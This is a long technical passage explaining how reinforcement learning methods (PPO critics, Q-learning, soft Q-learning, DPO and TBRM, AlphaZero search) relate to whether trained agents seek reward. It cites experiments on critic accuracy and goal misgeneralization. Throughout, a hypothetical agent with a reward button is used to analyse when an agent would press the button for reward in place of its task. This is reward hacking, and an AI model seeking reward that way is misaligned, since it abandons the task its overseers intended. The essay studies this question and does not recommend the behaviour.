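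With λ = 1, every word of the correct answer becomes more probable and every word of the wrong answer becomes less probable, and the critic affects only the size of the changes. With λ = 0, the first three words get the same advantages in both answers. The update makes "The" more probable even after the wrong answer, because the critic's prediction rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when the policy wrote that word. The prediction should have barely changed, since "The" hardly affects the chance of naming the right city.

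The reinforcer argument must therefore be amended for λ below 1, because part of what strengthens the policy's behaviour is reward that the critic predicted and the policy may never have received. Actual reward still corrects the critic. After each answer, the training program adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the return. The Sydney answer pulls all four predictions towards 0, and the Canberra answer pulls them towards 1. Over many answers, the predictions before "capital" and before "is" should settle near the policy's true success rate.

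In a four-word answer, λ = 0.95 gives nearly the same advantages as λ = 1, but in a long answer the two differ greatly. In the advantage of a token 100 places before the end, the final change in prediction, which contains the reward, has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a token 1,000 places before the end, the weight is almost zero. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this decay as one of two main reasons PPO failed on long chains of reasoning. Its remedy, VC-PPO, uses separate values of λ for the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets.

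A later method, VAPO, adapts λ to the length of the answer. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, λ = 1 − 1/(αH) for an answer of H tokens. The actual outcome then has a weight of roughly e^(−1/α) at the first token, however long the answer is. This weight is 51% for α = 1.5, 14% for α = 0.5 and 0.0045% for α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

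### How the update uses an advantage

PPO puts these advantages into the clipped objective that GRPO later adopted. Suppose a token had a probability of 50% when the policy wrote it and the clipping range ε is 0.2. Raising its probability beyond 60% doesn't improve the objective if its advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 40% if its advantage is negative. The clip only limits changes in the direction the advantage favors, so if updates for other tokens have lowered a token with a positive advantage to 30%, the gradient still raises its probability.

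During these updates the advantages are fixed numbers, and the program does not calculate which change to the policy would raise the critic's output. Soft actor-critic, a method common in robotics, calculates how the critic's estimate would change with the action and adjusts the actor to raise it, so "the actor maximizes its critic" describes its training quite literally. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that language-model developers use critics only to reduce variance, as PPO does, and have not explored the soft actor-critic approach.

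The example of the agent with a reward button illustrates this difference. Suppose pressing the button now takes two steps. The agent first reaches for it, then either presses it for a reward of 10 or withdraws its hand for 0. The agent has never pressed this button. The critic predicts 0.7 at the start of the episode but 10 once the agent's hand is on the button, because it has generalized badly from other buttons. In one episode, the agent reaches for the button by chance and then withdraws its hand.

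With λ = 1, the advantage of reaching is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, and the update makes reaching less likely. With λ = 0, it is 10 − 0.7 = 9.3, and the update strongly reinforces reaching for a button that has never produced any reward. The advantage changes sign at λ = 0.93. REINFORCE without a critic has no comparable way to reinforce a step towards an untried reward.

The same error has a small effect even with λ = 1. Withdrawing the hand has an advantage of −10, because the critic expected 10 and the agent received nothing. If the agent withdraws 99% of the time, a single update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of pressing from 1% to about 1.02%. The proof about baselines shows that such effects cancel on average, but that average includes the times the agent presses. Before the first press, only the updates that make pressing more likely have occurred.

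An accurate critic would not cause this. A policy that presses 1% of the time earns 0.1 on average from that position, less than the 0.7 it expects at the start, so reaching would get a negative advantage at any λ. The critic can move the policy towards an untried reward only by overrating a state, and further visits that end without a press would lower that rating. But if the agent pressed while the rating was still high, the reward of 10 would support the high rating.

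### What stays in the finished system

When training ends, the developers keep the policy. It samples each token from its own probabilities, without using the critic, the reward model or the reference model. The four questions therefore have the same answers for a language model trained with PPO as for R1, at least if its policy and critic were separate networks. The model estimates no reward at run time, and it fails the revaluation test.

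Some critics would be useless after training even if developers kept them. Wei and colleagues gave their critic information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem or the tests that would grade a task. This is legitimate as long as the hidden information does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose, but the critic would lack this information after training because users' questions don't come with answers. A developer can keep an ordinary critic and use it to guide decoding, but this creates a different system with a different answer to the first question.

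To save memory, many programmers let the actor and the critic share most of their layers and give each its own small output layer, or head. *CLaaS* (2026) trains an 8-billion-weight language model this way. The error in the critic's predictions then adjusts layers that the policy also uses. One objection to the reinforcer argument is that these shared layers have learned to predict return, so the policy has information about reward available at run time, even after someone deletes the critic's head.

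The objection is right that the information may be there, and for such a system we can't answer the first question with certainty from the code alone. But for the policy to use the information, its own head would have to turn a prediction of return into a preference between actions, and PPO would strengthen that connection only if it led to actions with higher advantages.

Developers can also prevent the critic from training the shared layers. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system for dark industrial buildings, uses the same layers for the policy and the critic but stops the critic's gradient from reaching them. Its designers wanted to keep an immature critic from disrupting the policy, but this also means the critic's prediction errors don't change the shared layers.

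### An actor that walked past its critic's favourite spot

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether a PPO actor goes where its critic's predictions are highest. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates every level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

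During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. Its actor and critic were feed-forward heads on a shared image-processing network, with no memory of earlier frames. Training used λ = 0.95.

The experimenters then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. The coin had some influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, new agents went for it far more reliably.

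Next they averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A second analysis, which measured how sensitive the output was to each pixel, was less conclusive. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the coin may still have had some influence.

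So far the actor and the critic seem to agree, because both favour the end of the level. To distinguish them, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. An actor that sought the states with the highest predicted value would have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In the episode that Langosco and colleagues show as typical, the critic's output peaked around the 35th time step, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

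The training history helps explain this. In every level, the agent had moved right before getting the reward, and the level had ended at the coin, so no update had ever involved a step beyond the wall. The rule "keep moving right" therefore fit all of the actor's experience. The critic had to learn which images come shortly before a reward, and a view of the end wall was a very good sign. The two rules produce the same results in the training levels and differ only when the agent can pass through the wall.

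The actor does not read the critic's output at run time, so the drop in predicted value beyond the wall did not affect it and could have done so only through further training. If PPO had continued on levels with permeable walls, the first steps past the peak would have produced negative δ, and the updates would have tended to make those steps rarer.

Langosco and colleagues say that in actor-critic methods, the actor learns to optimize the critic's value function. Their own result shows that this can fail to describe what the trained actor does in a new situation. It also weakens the objection about shared weights, because the actor and critic heads used the same underlying layers and still learned different rules. A policy can therefore use layers that predict return without choosing actions based on that prediction.

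But this was one game and a small network without memory, and the scene beyond the wall was new to both heads. A large language model has far more capacity to represent how it earns reward and to connect that knowledge to its choices. The experiment also doesn't test for a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because collecting the coin was both the task and the only source of reward. The experiment does show an agent failing to collect available reward because training had reinforced something that used to accompany it.

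### How accurate critics of language models are

A policy that did maximize its critic would be limited by the accuracy of the critic's predictions. This accuracy is hard to measure in games, but a language model can resume from any unfinished answer given the text so far. Researchers can therefore estimate an unfinished answer's true value by generating many completions and counting how many are correct.

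Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with values measured from 256 completions at each reasoning step. They trained models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and they report the critic's errors mainly for the larger model on the harder set, MATH. Few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value at first, but about 65% were by the end of training. The critic often gave high values to answers that were almost certain to fail and low values to answers that were almost certain to succeed. Its errors were also larger at later reasoning steps.

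They then generated five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so at close to the chance rate of one in five. A policy that picked its next step by this critic's predictions would have done hardly better than one that picked at random.

Explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality, is the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. Here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. Both results can be true if the critic mostly recognizes which problems are easy. That alone would account for much of the variation in returns, but it would not help in choosing between two steps in the same solution.

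The ranking test is hard because most steps hardly affect the chance of success, and the best of five is often only slightly better than the next best. But near-ties cannot fully explain the critic's poor result, because Kazemnejad and colleagues identified the best step with high accuracy using rough value estimates from only nine completions. When they replaced the critic's predictions with these estimates and left the rest of PPO unchanged, the 7-billion-weight model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, even though each training step took up to twice as long.

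Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the critic's prediction rises and falls with the true chance of success between two points in an answer. They used a newer model with 8 billion weights. At five stages of training, they had the model write eight answers to each of 64 problems, then measured the chance of success at nine points in every answer by generating 128 completions from each point. The PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, no better than a coin toss. When the model falsely claimed in one answer to have found the only solution to an equation, the measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

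Training with this critic still raised the model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%, close to the 38.5% that GRPO reached without a critic. The poor critic probably did little harm because Wang and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments. With that setting, each token's advantage includes the reward that the answer actually earned, so a poor prediction mainly adds noise. This case is useful for the reinforcer argument because the policy improved a great deal even though the only component that predicted reward could not distinguish good steps from bad ones.

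The critic's training targets explain some of its weakness. Every token in an answer has the same target, 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, so a correct answer with a pointless detour teaches the critic to predict success throughout the detour. The critic has to compare many answers to learn that a particular step matters. The VC-PPO paper reports a further problem in how developers initialize the critic, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* attributes to the common practice of copying the reward model. Training the critic for a while before updating the policy reduces the problem.

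Wang and colleagues changed the form of the prediction. If V is the probability of success, Bayes' rule gives the effect of writing one more token a:

$$\ln\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \ln\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \ln\frac{\Pr(a \mid S_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a \mid S_t, \text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 50% and the policy writes a token that is three times as common in successful completions as in failures, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance rises to 75%. Their critic outputs a change in log-odds for each token, adds up the changes and converts the total into a probability.

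With the policy held fixed, this raised accuracy on the direction of change only from 50.70% to 52.71%. In full training runs, however, average benchmark accuracy reached 45.9%, 8.4 points higher than with ordinary PPO. The new critic's predictions were also closer to the measured values overall, which may have mattered more than its accuracy on direction, since with λ = 1 the advantage depends only on the level of the prediction.

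Other researchers have tried to detect a bad critic or build a more capable one. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. A negative value means subtracting the critic's prediction leaves more variation than subtracting a constant would. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic generate written reasoning before it outputs a value, and finds that it then ranks candidate actions more reliably.

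Wei and colleagues measured a critic's overall contribution by comparing PPO with GRPO at different batch sizes (the number of attempts used in each update). Their more than 1,200 training runs included simulated control tasks, mathematics and language models working at a computer terminal. PPO generally scored higher with small batches. On the terminal tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, but the mathematics results, from three runs per setting, followed a similar pattern.

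They explain this by two properties of each method's update. One is alignment, c, the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient of expected reward. The other is a noise scale, ν. For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

In the longest version of a simulated runner task, GRPO's noise scale was about 4,032. Even with perfect alignment, a batch of 64 attempts would give an expected cosine of 0.125, while a batch of 65,536 would give 0.97. A critic can reduce the noise, which helps most when batches are small. But when the policy learns from the critic's predicted reward, the critic's errors can turn updates away from the direction that raises actual reward. This lowers the alignment, c, and a larger batch cannot correct it. In the runner task, every version of PPO that bootstrapped had lower alignment than GRPO, and the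 version that relied most on its critic lost more alignment as training went on.

Large-scale training with critics has continued, although methods without them became the default for language models. *S3AC* (2026) reports using a critic to train a model with 397 billion weights. Even if critics improve, a policy trained with a separate critic network will still be deployed without it. But if the policy and critic share layers, the deployed policy would keep layers that had learned to predict return well. The CoinRun agent would be a poor guide to what such a policy might do with that prediction, because its critic did not register the coin.

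## Deep Q-learning: choosing the action with the highest estimated return

PPO discards its critic when training ends, but a Q-learning agent still needs its estimates of return to choose actions. Its Q-function estimates the return for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, point out that value-based agents have no explicit policy and act by querying their value estimates. "The agent maximizes estimated return" therefore literally describes the code. Whether such an agent aims at reward in any stronger sense depends on where the estimates come from.

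### The Bellman update

Q-learning adjusts one estimate after every action. If the agent took action A in state S, received reward R and arrived in state S′, the update is

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\big]$$

The target is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it. If the episode ends at S′, the target is just R. The rule is named after Richard Bellman, in whose equation the Q-function of the best possible policy equals its target on average.

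The target uses the next action with the highest estimated return, whatever the agent did next. Q-learning can therefore learn from another policy's experience and combine parts of separate episodes. In the two-step button example from the discussion of PPO, the agent must first reach for the button and then press it for a reward of 10. Suppose the agent reaches and then withdraws its hand in one episode, and in another it starts with its hand on the button and presses. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and every estimate starting at 0, the press raises the estimate for pressing to 5. When the program next processes the reaching step from the first episode, the target is 5, so the estimate for reaching rises to 2.5. The reward for tidying is never more than 1, so the agent now prefers to reach for the button and press it, a sequence it has never carried out.

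REINFORCE could not have strengthened the reaching, because it strengthens only actions from the rewarded episode. Turner's original wording, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, does not fit this case either.

### The deep Q-network

A table with one entry for each pair of state and action is enough for a small maze. An Atari game has far too many possible screens, so DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that takes the last four screen images and outputs an estimate of the return for each joystick action. DeepMind published this system, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Nature* in 2015.

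A network that learns from its own predictions tends to be unstable, so DeepMind used two methods to limit the instability. Experience replay stores the most recent million steps and trains on random samples of them, so successive updates do not all come from the same few seconds of play. A target network, an older copy of the Q-network, supplies the estimates used in the target. The program refreshed this copy only once every 10,000 updates so that the target would not shift each time the Q-network changed.

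To find out which actions are good, the agent has to try some that look bad. DQN used epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated return. DeepMind lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of each game.

DQN used the same design and settings for 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before the first reward. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, a descendant of DQN with much more elaborate exploration, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a larger set.

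DeepMind also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that it could use the same learning rate for every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a 200-point ghost therefore counted the same as a 10-point pellet. DQN maximized an estimate of the return from these clipped rewards, not of the game's score.

### The button under Q-learning

In the one-step version of the example, the reward is 1 for tidying, 0 for waiting and 10 for pressing the button. Suppose all three estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ties go to tidying. The first tidying raises the estimate for tidying to 0.5, which makes it the greedy choice, meaning the action with the highest estimate. From then on, the agent presses the button only if it acts at random and picks the button from the three options, which has a probability of 0.1 × 1/3, or 1/30, per decision. The agent has about a 3.4% chance of making 100 decisions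 without pressing the button.

One press raises the button's estimate from 0 to 5. The estimate for tidying cannot exceed 1, so the greedy choice immediately switches to the button, and the probability of pressing it rises from 3.3% to 93.3%. Under REINFORCE, a single press raised that probability from 1% to only 4.3%.

An agent with the same starting estimates and no random exploration would tidy forever. If the designer instead starts all three estimates at 20, even an agent with ε = 0 tries every action, because each result falls short of the estimate and lowers it, leaving an untried action with the highest estimate. After one try each, the estimates are 10.5 for tidying, 10 for waiting and 15 for pressing, and from then on the agent presses almost every time.

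Generalization by a neural network can also lead the agent to press the button. Suppose the agent learned in a different room, where pressing gave a reward of 10 and tidying gave 20. Both a policy-gradient agent and a Q-learning agent would learn to tidy there. In the new room, where tidying gives only 1, the policy-gradient agent may well carry over its habit of leaving the button alone. The Q-learning agent will press the button on its first visit if its network still estimates 10 for pressing and correctly estimates 1 for tidying, even though nothing has ever reinforced choosing the button over tidying. The reinforcer argument fails here in a way it did not for R1, because the agent selects its action directly from a stored prediction of reward.

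Even so, the stored prediction only summarizes past rewards. If the designer disconnects the button after the agent has pressed it long enough for its estimate to be close to 10, the agent still presses it on 93.3% of decisions without further training. Like the maze agent with a table of action values, it fails the revaluation test.

If training continues, the estimate falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, so the agent returns to tidying after four unrewarded presses. DQN would take longer because its replay memory would still be full of presses that earned a reward of 10, and replaying them would raise the estimate again until newer experience had replaced them.

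### What the convergence theorem requires

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan published a proof that its estimates converge to the optimal values. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a finite number of states and actions, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a rate that makes their sum infinite but the sum of their squares finite. Under these conditions, if pressing a button that gives a reward of 10 yields the highest return, the agent's greedy policy will eventually be to press it.

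Turner challenges the exploration condition by replying that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. This is a strong objection for a robot that can fall down the stairs. DQN's failure at Montezuma's Revenge suggests that the condition can't be met in practice even where dying does no lasting harm. With 18 joystick actions and ε = 0.1, the probability of taking one specific non-greedy action is 1 in 180, so the probability of taking five specific ones in a row is about 1 in 190 billion.

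But even if the reply is correct, the agent may still find the button; it just isn't guaranteed to. The agent in the example pressed it after about 30 decisions on average, without having to try every action infinitely often, and one press was enough. Many developers also train agents in simulators, where a fatal action only restarts the program. Whether an agent finds a particular source of reward depends on how easily its usual behaviour leads there, which the theorem does not address.

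The theorem also doesn't apply to DQN, which has no table. Bista lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls. When a system combines a network, targets built from its own predictions, and experience from another policy, its estimates can grow without limit. Sutton and Barto call this combination "the deadly triad".

### How the maximum picks out errors

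If 18 actions are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the 18 averages about 1.8, because taking the maximum selects the action with the largest positive error.

In Q-learning this happens during training as well as at run time, because the target also contains a maximum. An inflated estimate for one state raises the target for the state before it, whose estimate may add its own error. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.1 at every step can accumulate to 9.9.

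An agent that is still learning corrects some overestimates by taking the overrated actions, but it rarely takes underrated actions, so it rarely corrects those estimates this way.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias in the target. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. To build a target for the first set, the program uses the first set to pick the best next action and the second set to say what that action is worth:

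$$R + \gamma\, Q_2\big(S', \arg\max_a Q_1(S',a)\big)$$

If the two sets make independent errors, an action that the first set overrates by chance gets an unbiased value from the second. The method can then underestimate the highest value, because the action it picks may not be the best one. Double DQN applies the same idea with less overhead by using the current network to pick the action and the target network to value it. With either method, the agent still acts by choosing the action with the highest estimate, though the estimates are usually better.

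In offline training the agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's behaviour, so it can't test an overrated action by trying it. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss for each logged state S and action A:

$$\ln \sum_a e^{Q(S,a)} - Q(S,A)$$

The penalty lowers estimates that are high compared with the others and raises the estimate of the action in the log. Suppose a log contains only tidying and waiting, and the network, generalizing from other buttons, estimates 10 for pressing. The penalty lowers that estimate, and the log contains no presses whose rewards could counteract this. The estimate keeps falling until it is below the one for tidying, so the agent doesn't press the button, even though the original estimate of 10 was correct.

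This penalty is also the standard loss for imitation learning if the Q-values are exponentiated and normalized into probabilities. So the usual way to protect a Q-learning agent from errors in its own value estimates is to train it partly to imitate whoever produced the logged data.

### Soft Q-learning and policy gradients

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) showed in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that the two families make the same updates under certain conditions. They look sharply different in the examples so far because policy gradients strengthen the actions the agent took, while Q-learning estimates each action's return and picks the action with the highest estimate.

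Both methods must pursue the expected reward minus a KL penalty like the one in PPO, here with weight τ and reference policy π̄. Instead of taking a maximum, the agent then samples from a softened version of it:

$$\pi(a) = \bar\pi(a)\, e^{(q(a)-v)/\tau}, \qquad v = \tau \ln \sum_a \bar\pi(a)\, e^{q(a)/\tau}$$

Here q(a) is the estimate for action a, and v is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When τ is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest estimate.

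The proof is easiest to follow for a single decision. Solving the first formula for q gives

$$q(a) = v + \tau \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(q(a) − r)², so each update moves the weights along (r − q(a))∇q(a). Substituting the expression for q splits this into two parts:

$$\Big(r - v - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}\Big)\big(\tau\, \nabla \ln \pi(a) + \nabla v\big)$$

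The part with ∇ ln π is REINFORCE with v as the baseline and a KL penalty on the reward. The part with ∇v trains v as a critic to predict the penalized reward. For decisions that take several steps, Schulman and colleagues make the same substitution with multi-step returns.

The button example shows the split in numbers. Let the reference be the starting policy (60% tidy, 39% wait, 1% press), with τ = 1 and all estimates at 0. The average push on each estimate, before multiplying by the step size, is then:

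| Action | Soft Q-learning | Policy-gradient part | Critic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.420 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.273 | 0.273 |
| Press | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.007 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy-gradient part for pressing is 0.0093, the same as the average change under REINFORCE. The critic part shrinks as v approaches the average reward.

The equivalence holds only if the agent samples its actions from the current softened policy, which rules out DQN's replay of old experience. The updates match on average, but individual samples can differ. The equivalence also fixes the weight of the critic part at 1/τ relative to the policy gradient. With discounting, it applies to the common version of the policy gradient that omits the factor γᵗ, and Nota and Thomas showed that this version need not be the gradient of any function.

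With the usual τ = 0.01, soft Q-learning gives the critic part a fixed weight of 100, where a standard actor-critic program uses 0.5. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that a weight of 100 made both methods unstable. After they rescaled the gradients, soft Q-learning with no target network or epsilon-greedy schedule closely followed the learning curves of the actor-critic method.

They also changed one line of DQN to replace the maximum in the target with a softened version. One variant did slightly better than standard DQN and another did worse. The two variants differed only by a constant added to the reward, which encouraged longer games, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of softening itself.

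*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument from convex analysis that is rigorous for single decisions and heuristic beyond them. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) showed that action values which satisfy the softened Bellman equation correspond to the optimal policy's probabilities along any sequence of actions, whichever policy produced it. The condition about sampling therefore applies to the updates during learning and not to the optimum.

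The formula for q has an awkward implication for the reinforcer argument. If policy-gradient training with a KL penalty reached its optimum, each action's advantage would equal τ times the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference. An outside observer could then estimate advantages from a policy with no critic or Q-function. When the penalty is weak, the optimum is also no safer than a greedy agent. In the button example, the optimal policy presses 99.1% of the time with τ = 1 and 2.5% of the time with τ = 10, regardless of which family of methods finds it.

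The remaining differences are practical. Q-learning can learn from experience collected by earlier policies or other agents, and can combine parts of different episodes, which basic policy gradients cannot do. DQN also takes a hard maximum over its estimates, so one surprising reward can reverse its choice. Schulman and colleagues suggest that the equivalence may partly explain why Q-learning works even though its estimates are often very inaccurate. If so, some Q-learning agents succeed less because they predict return accurately than because the same updates also reinforce rewarded actions.

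### Reading a language model's logits as Q-values

A language model outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and exponentiating and normalizing the logits gives the token probabilities. A soft Q-learning agent turns its Q-values into action probabilities in the same way. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to reinterpret Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. DPO has no separate reward model, and the language model generates no new answers during training.

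Their derivation starts from a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends on the difference between the two total rewards. They then solve the softened Bellman equation for the reward. Added up over an answer y to a question x, it gives

$$\text{total reward} = V(x) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The value of the question, V(x), is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Training can therefore fit the preferences by adjusting only the model's probabilities. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the other. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 40, or 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% chance that people prefer the first answer.

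Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, there is a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions over tokens and optimal Q-functions. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function "for some reward function".

The theorem shows only that a model is optimal for some reward, not that R1 estimates reward when it answers, so it does not undo the distinction between a policy and a maximizer of estimated return. It applies equally to a model that has only learned to predict text, and even to a network with random weights. Anyone can solve the equation backwards for the reward that would make a given model optimal, but that reward need not resemble one anybody used. Adding a constant to every logit at one position also changes the implied values without changing the model's behaviour.

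The case for reading the logits as Q-values is stronger in a DPO model, because training fitted the implied reward to human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simple search for answers with higher total likelihood gave meaningfully better results than the model's ordinary output. The developer's choice of temperature also matters. At temperature 1 the program samples from the probabilities, but at temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest logit, which is the same operation DQN performs if the logits are Q-values.

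### Training language models with value-based methods

Value-based training of language models was rare until recently. One obstacle, according to *Q-SFT* (2024), is that value learning differs so much from next-token prediction that developers have had to add new output layers with untrained weights. *Q-SFT* instead recasts Q-learning as supervised fine-tuning. Another obstacle is stability. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that developers avoided Q-learning because repeatedly updating a model towards its own predictions is hard to reconcile with training at the scale of language models.

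The ordinary Bellman update also needs a reward at each step; otherwise it must pass a single final reward back through thousands of tokens. A designer can supply rewards for each step in small path-finding problems. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trains a model's logits as Q-values, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every step between unconnected points. Nobody has an equivalent rule for scoring each word of a mathematical proof.

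Yuan and colleagues avoid both problems by adding up the Bellman errors over a whole answer before squaring. Nearly all the intermediate values cancel, and the loss for one answer is

$$\Big(V(x) + \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

TBRM computes V(x) from the model's own logits for the first token of the answer, so it needs no critic. It also needs no clipping and only one answer per question.

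They trained two versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The averages below follow from their published scores, in percent:

| Method | Answers per question | Average, 1.5 billion weights | Average, 7 billion weights | AIME 2024, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 23.8 | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
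| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 30.5 |

With one answer per question, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.3 times as fast. It ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four answers, but its average accuracy was about one point lower. TBRM's accuracy gains over the policy-gradient methods are small. Its 1.6-point lead over GRPO on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, amounts to about half a problem. The results show that a value-based method can keep up with PPO and GRPO at this scale, but they are weak evidence that it is better.

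It is also doubtful that TBRM differs much from a policy gradient method. The gradient of its loss is ∇ ln π(y | x) multiplied by a number that contains the reward, a baseline and a KL term, just as in soft Q-learning with a whole answer as a single action. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can learn from answers from any policy, but in the experiments each batch came from the current model. The average update is then a policy gradient plus a critic term, so reward entered the training of these models in much the same way as it entered R1's.

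The trained model's logits are far from the optimal Q-function for the reward that trained it. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, so if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, r/β is 500. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 25% of the time. The loss is zero for every answer only if correct answers become four times as likely and each wrong answer becomes less likely by a factor of about e⁴⁹⁹. The optimal model would therefore almost never fail a problem that the reference model could solve even occasionally. The trained model solved 30.5% of attempts at AIME 2024, up from 10.6%. By the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues, its logits are the optimal Q-function for some other reward.

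Yuan and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0 on three of the six benchmarks. In those runs, the program took the maximum over logits that training had treated as estimates of return, so the model belongs with DQN on the first two of the four questions. On the other two, it matches a frozen DQN, because nothing corrects the logits after training and a change in the checker would not alter them.

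*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, October 2026), a successor, further weakens the link between logits and return. It samples several answers to each question and subtracts from each answer's error the average error of the others. The model was tested on Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target. With this baseline, accuracy on the answers sampled in training rose from 61% to 73%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 rose from 74% to 84%. The accuracy of a single answer rose only from 55% to 56%.

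It reached 64% when Li also relabelled failures. If the target is 50 and the model's arithmetic comes to 48, the program rewrites the question to ask for 48 and trains the model on the attempt as a success. These results come from one puzzle, so they may not carry over to harder reasoning.

All the answers in a group share the same question, so they have the same V(x), which cancels when the program subtracts one error from another. The difference trains the model only on how much more likely a correct answer should be than a wrong one. Li gives this relative part between 80% and 99% of the weight in the loss, and only the rest ties the logits to an actual amount of return.

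## AlphaZero: tree search with a learned evaluator

A deep Q-network picks the currently available action with the highest estimated value. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), also uses a network to estimate how good a position is, but it simulates possible continuations before it moves. Some simulations reach the end of the game, where the rules give an exact result of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. This result is the only reward in the system. Reward can therefore be part of AlphaZero's computation at run time as well as in training. People who agree on how the program works still disagree about whether it optimizes reward.

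### A network and a search that train each other

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value v, an estimate of the final result. The program uses both in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the value back up the path. Each move in the tree has a value Q, the average of all the evaluations below it. If a simulation reaches a finished game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's value.

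At each position on the way down, the program selects the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

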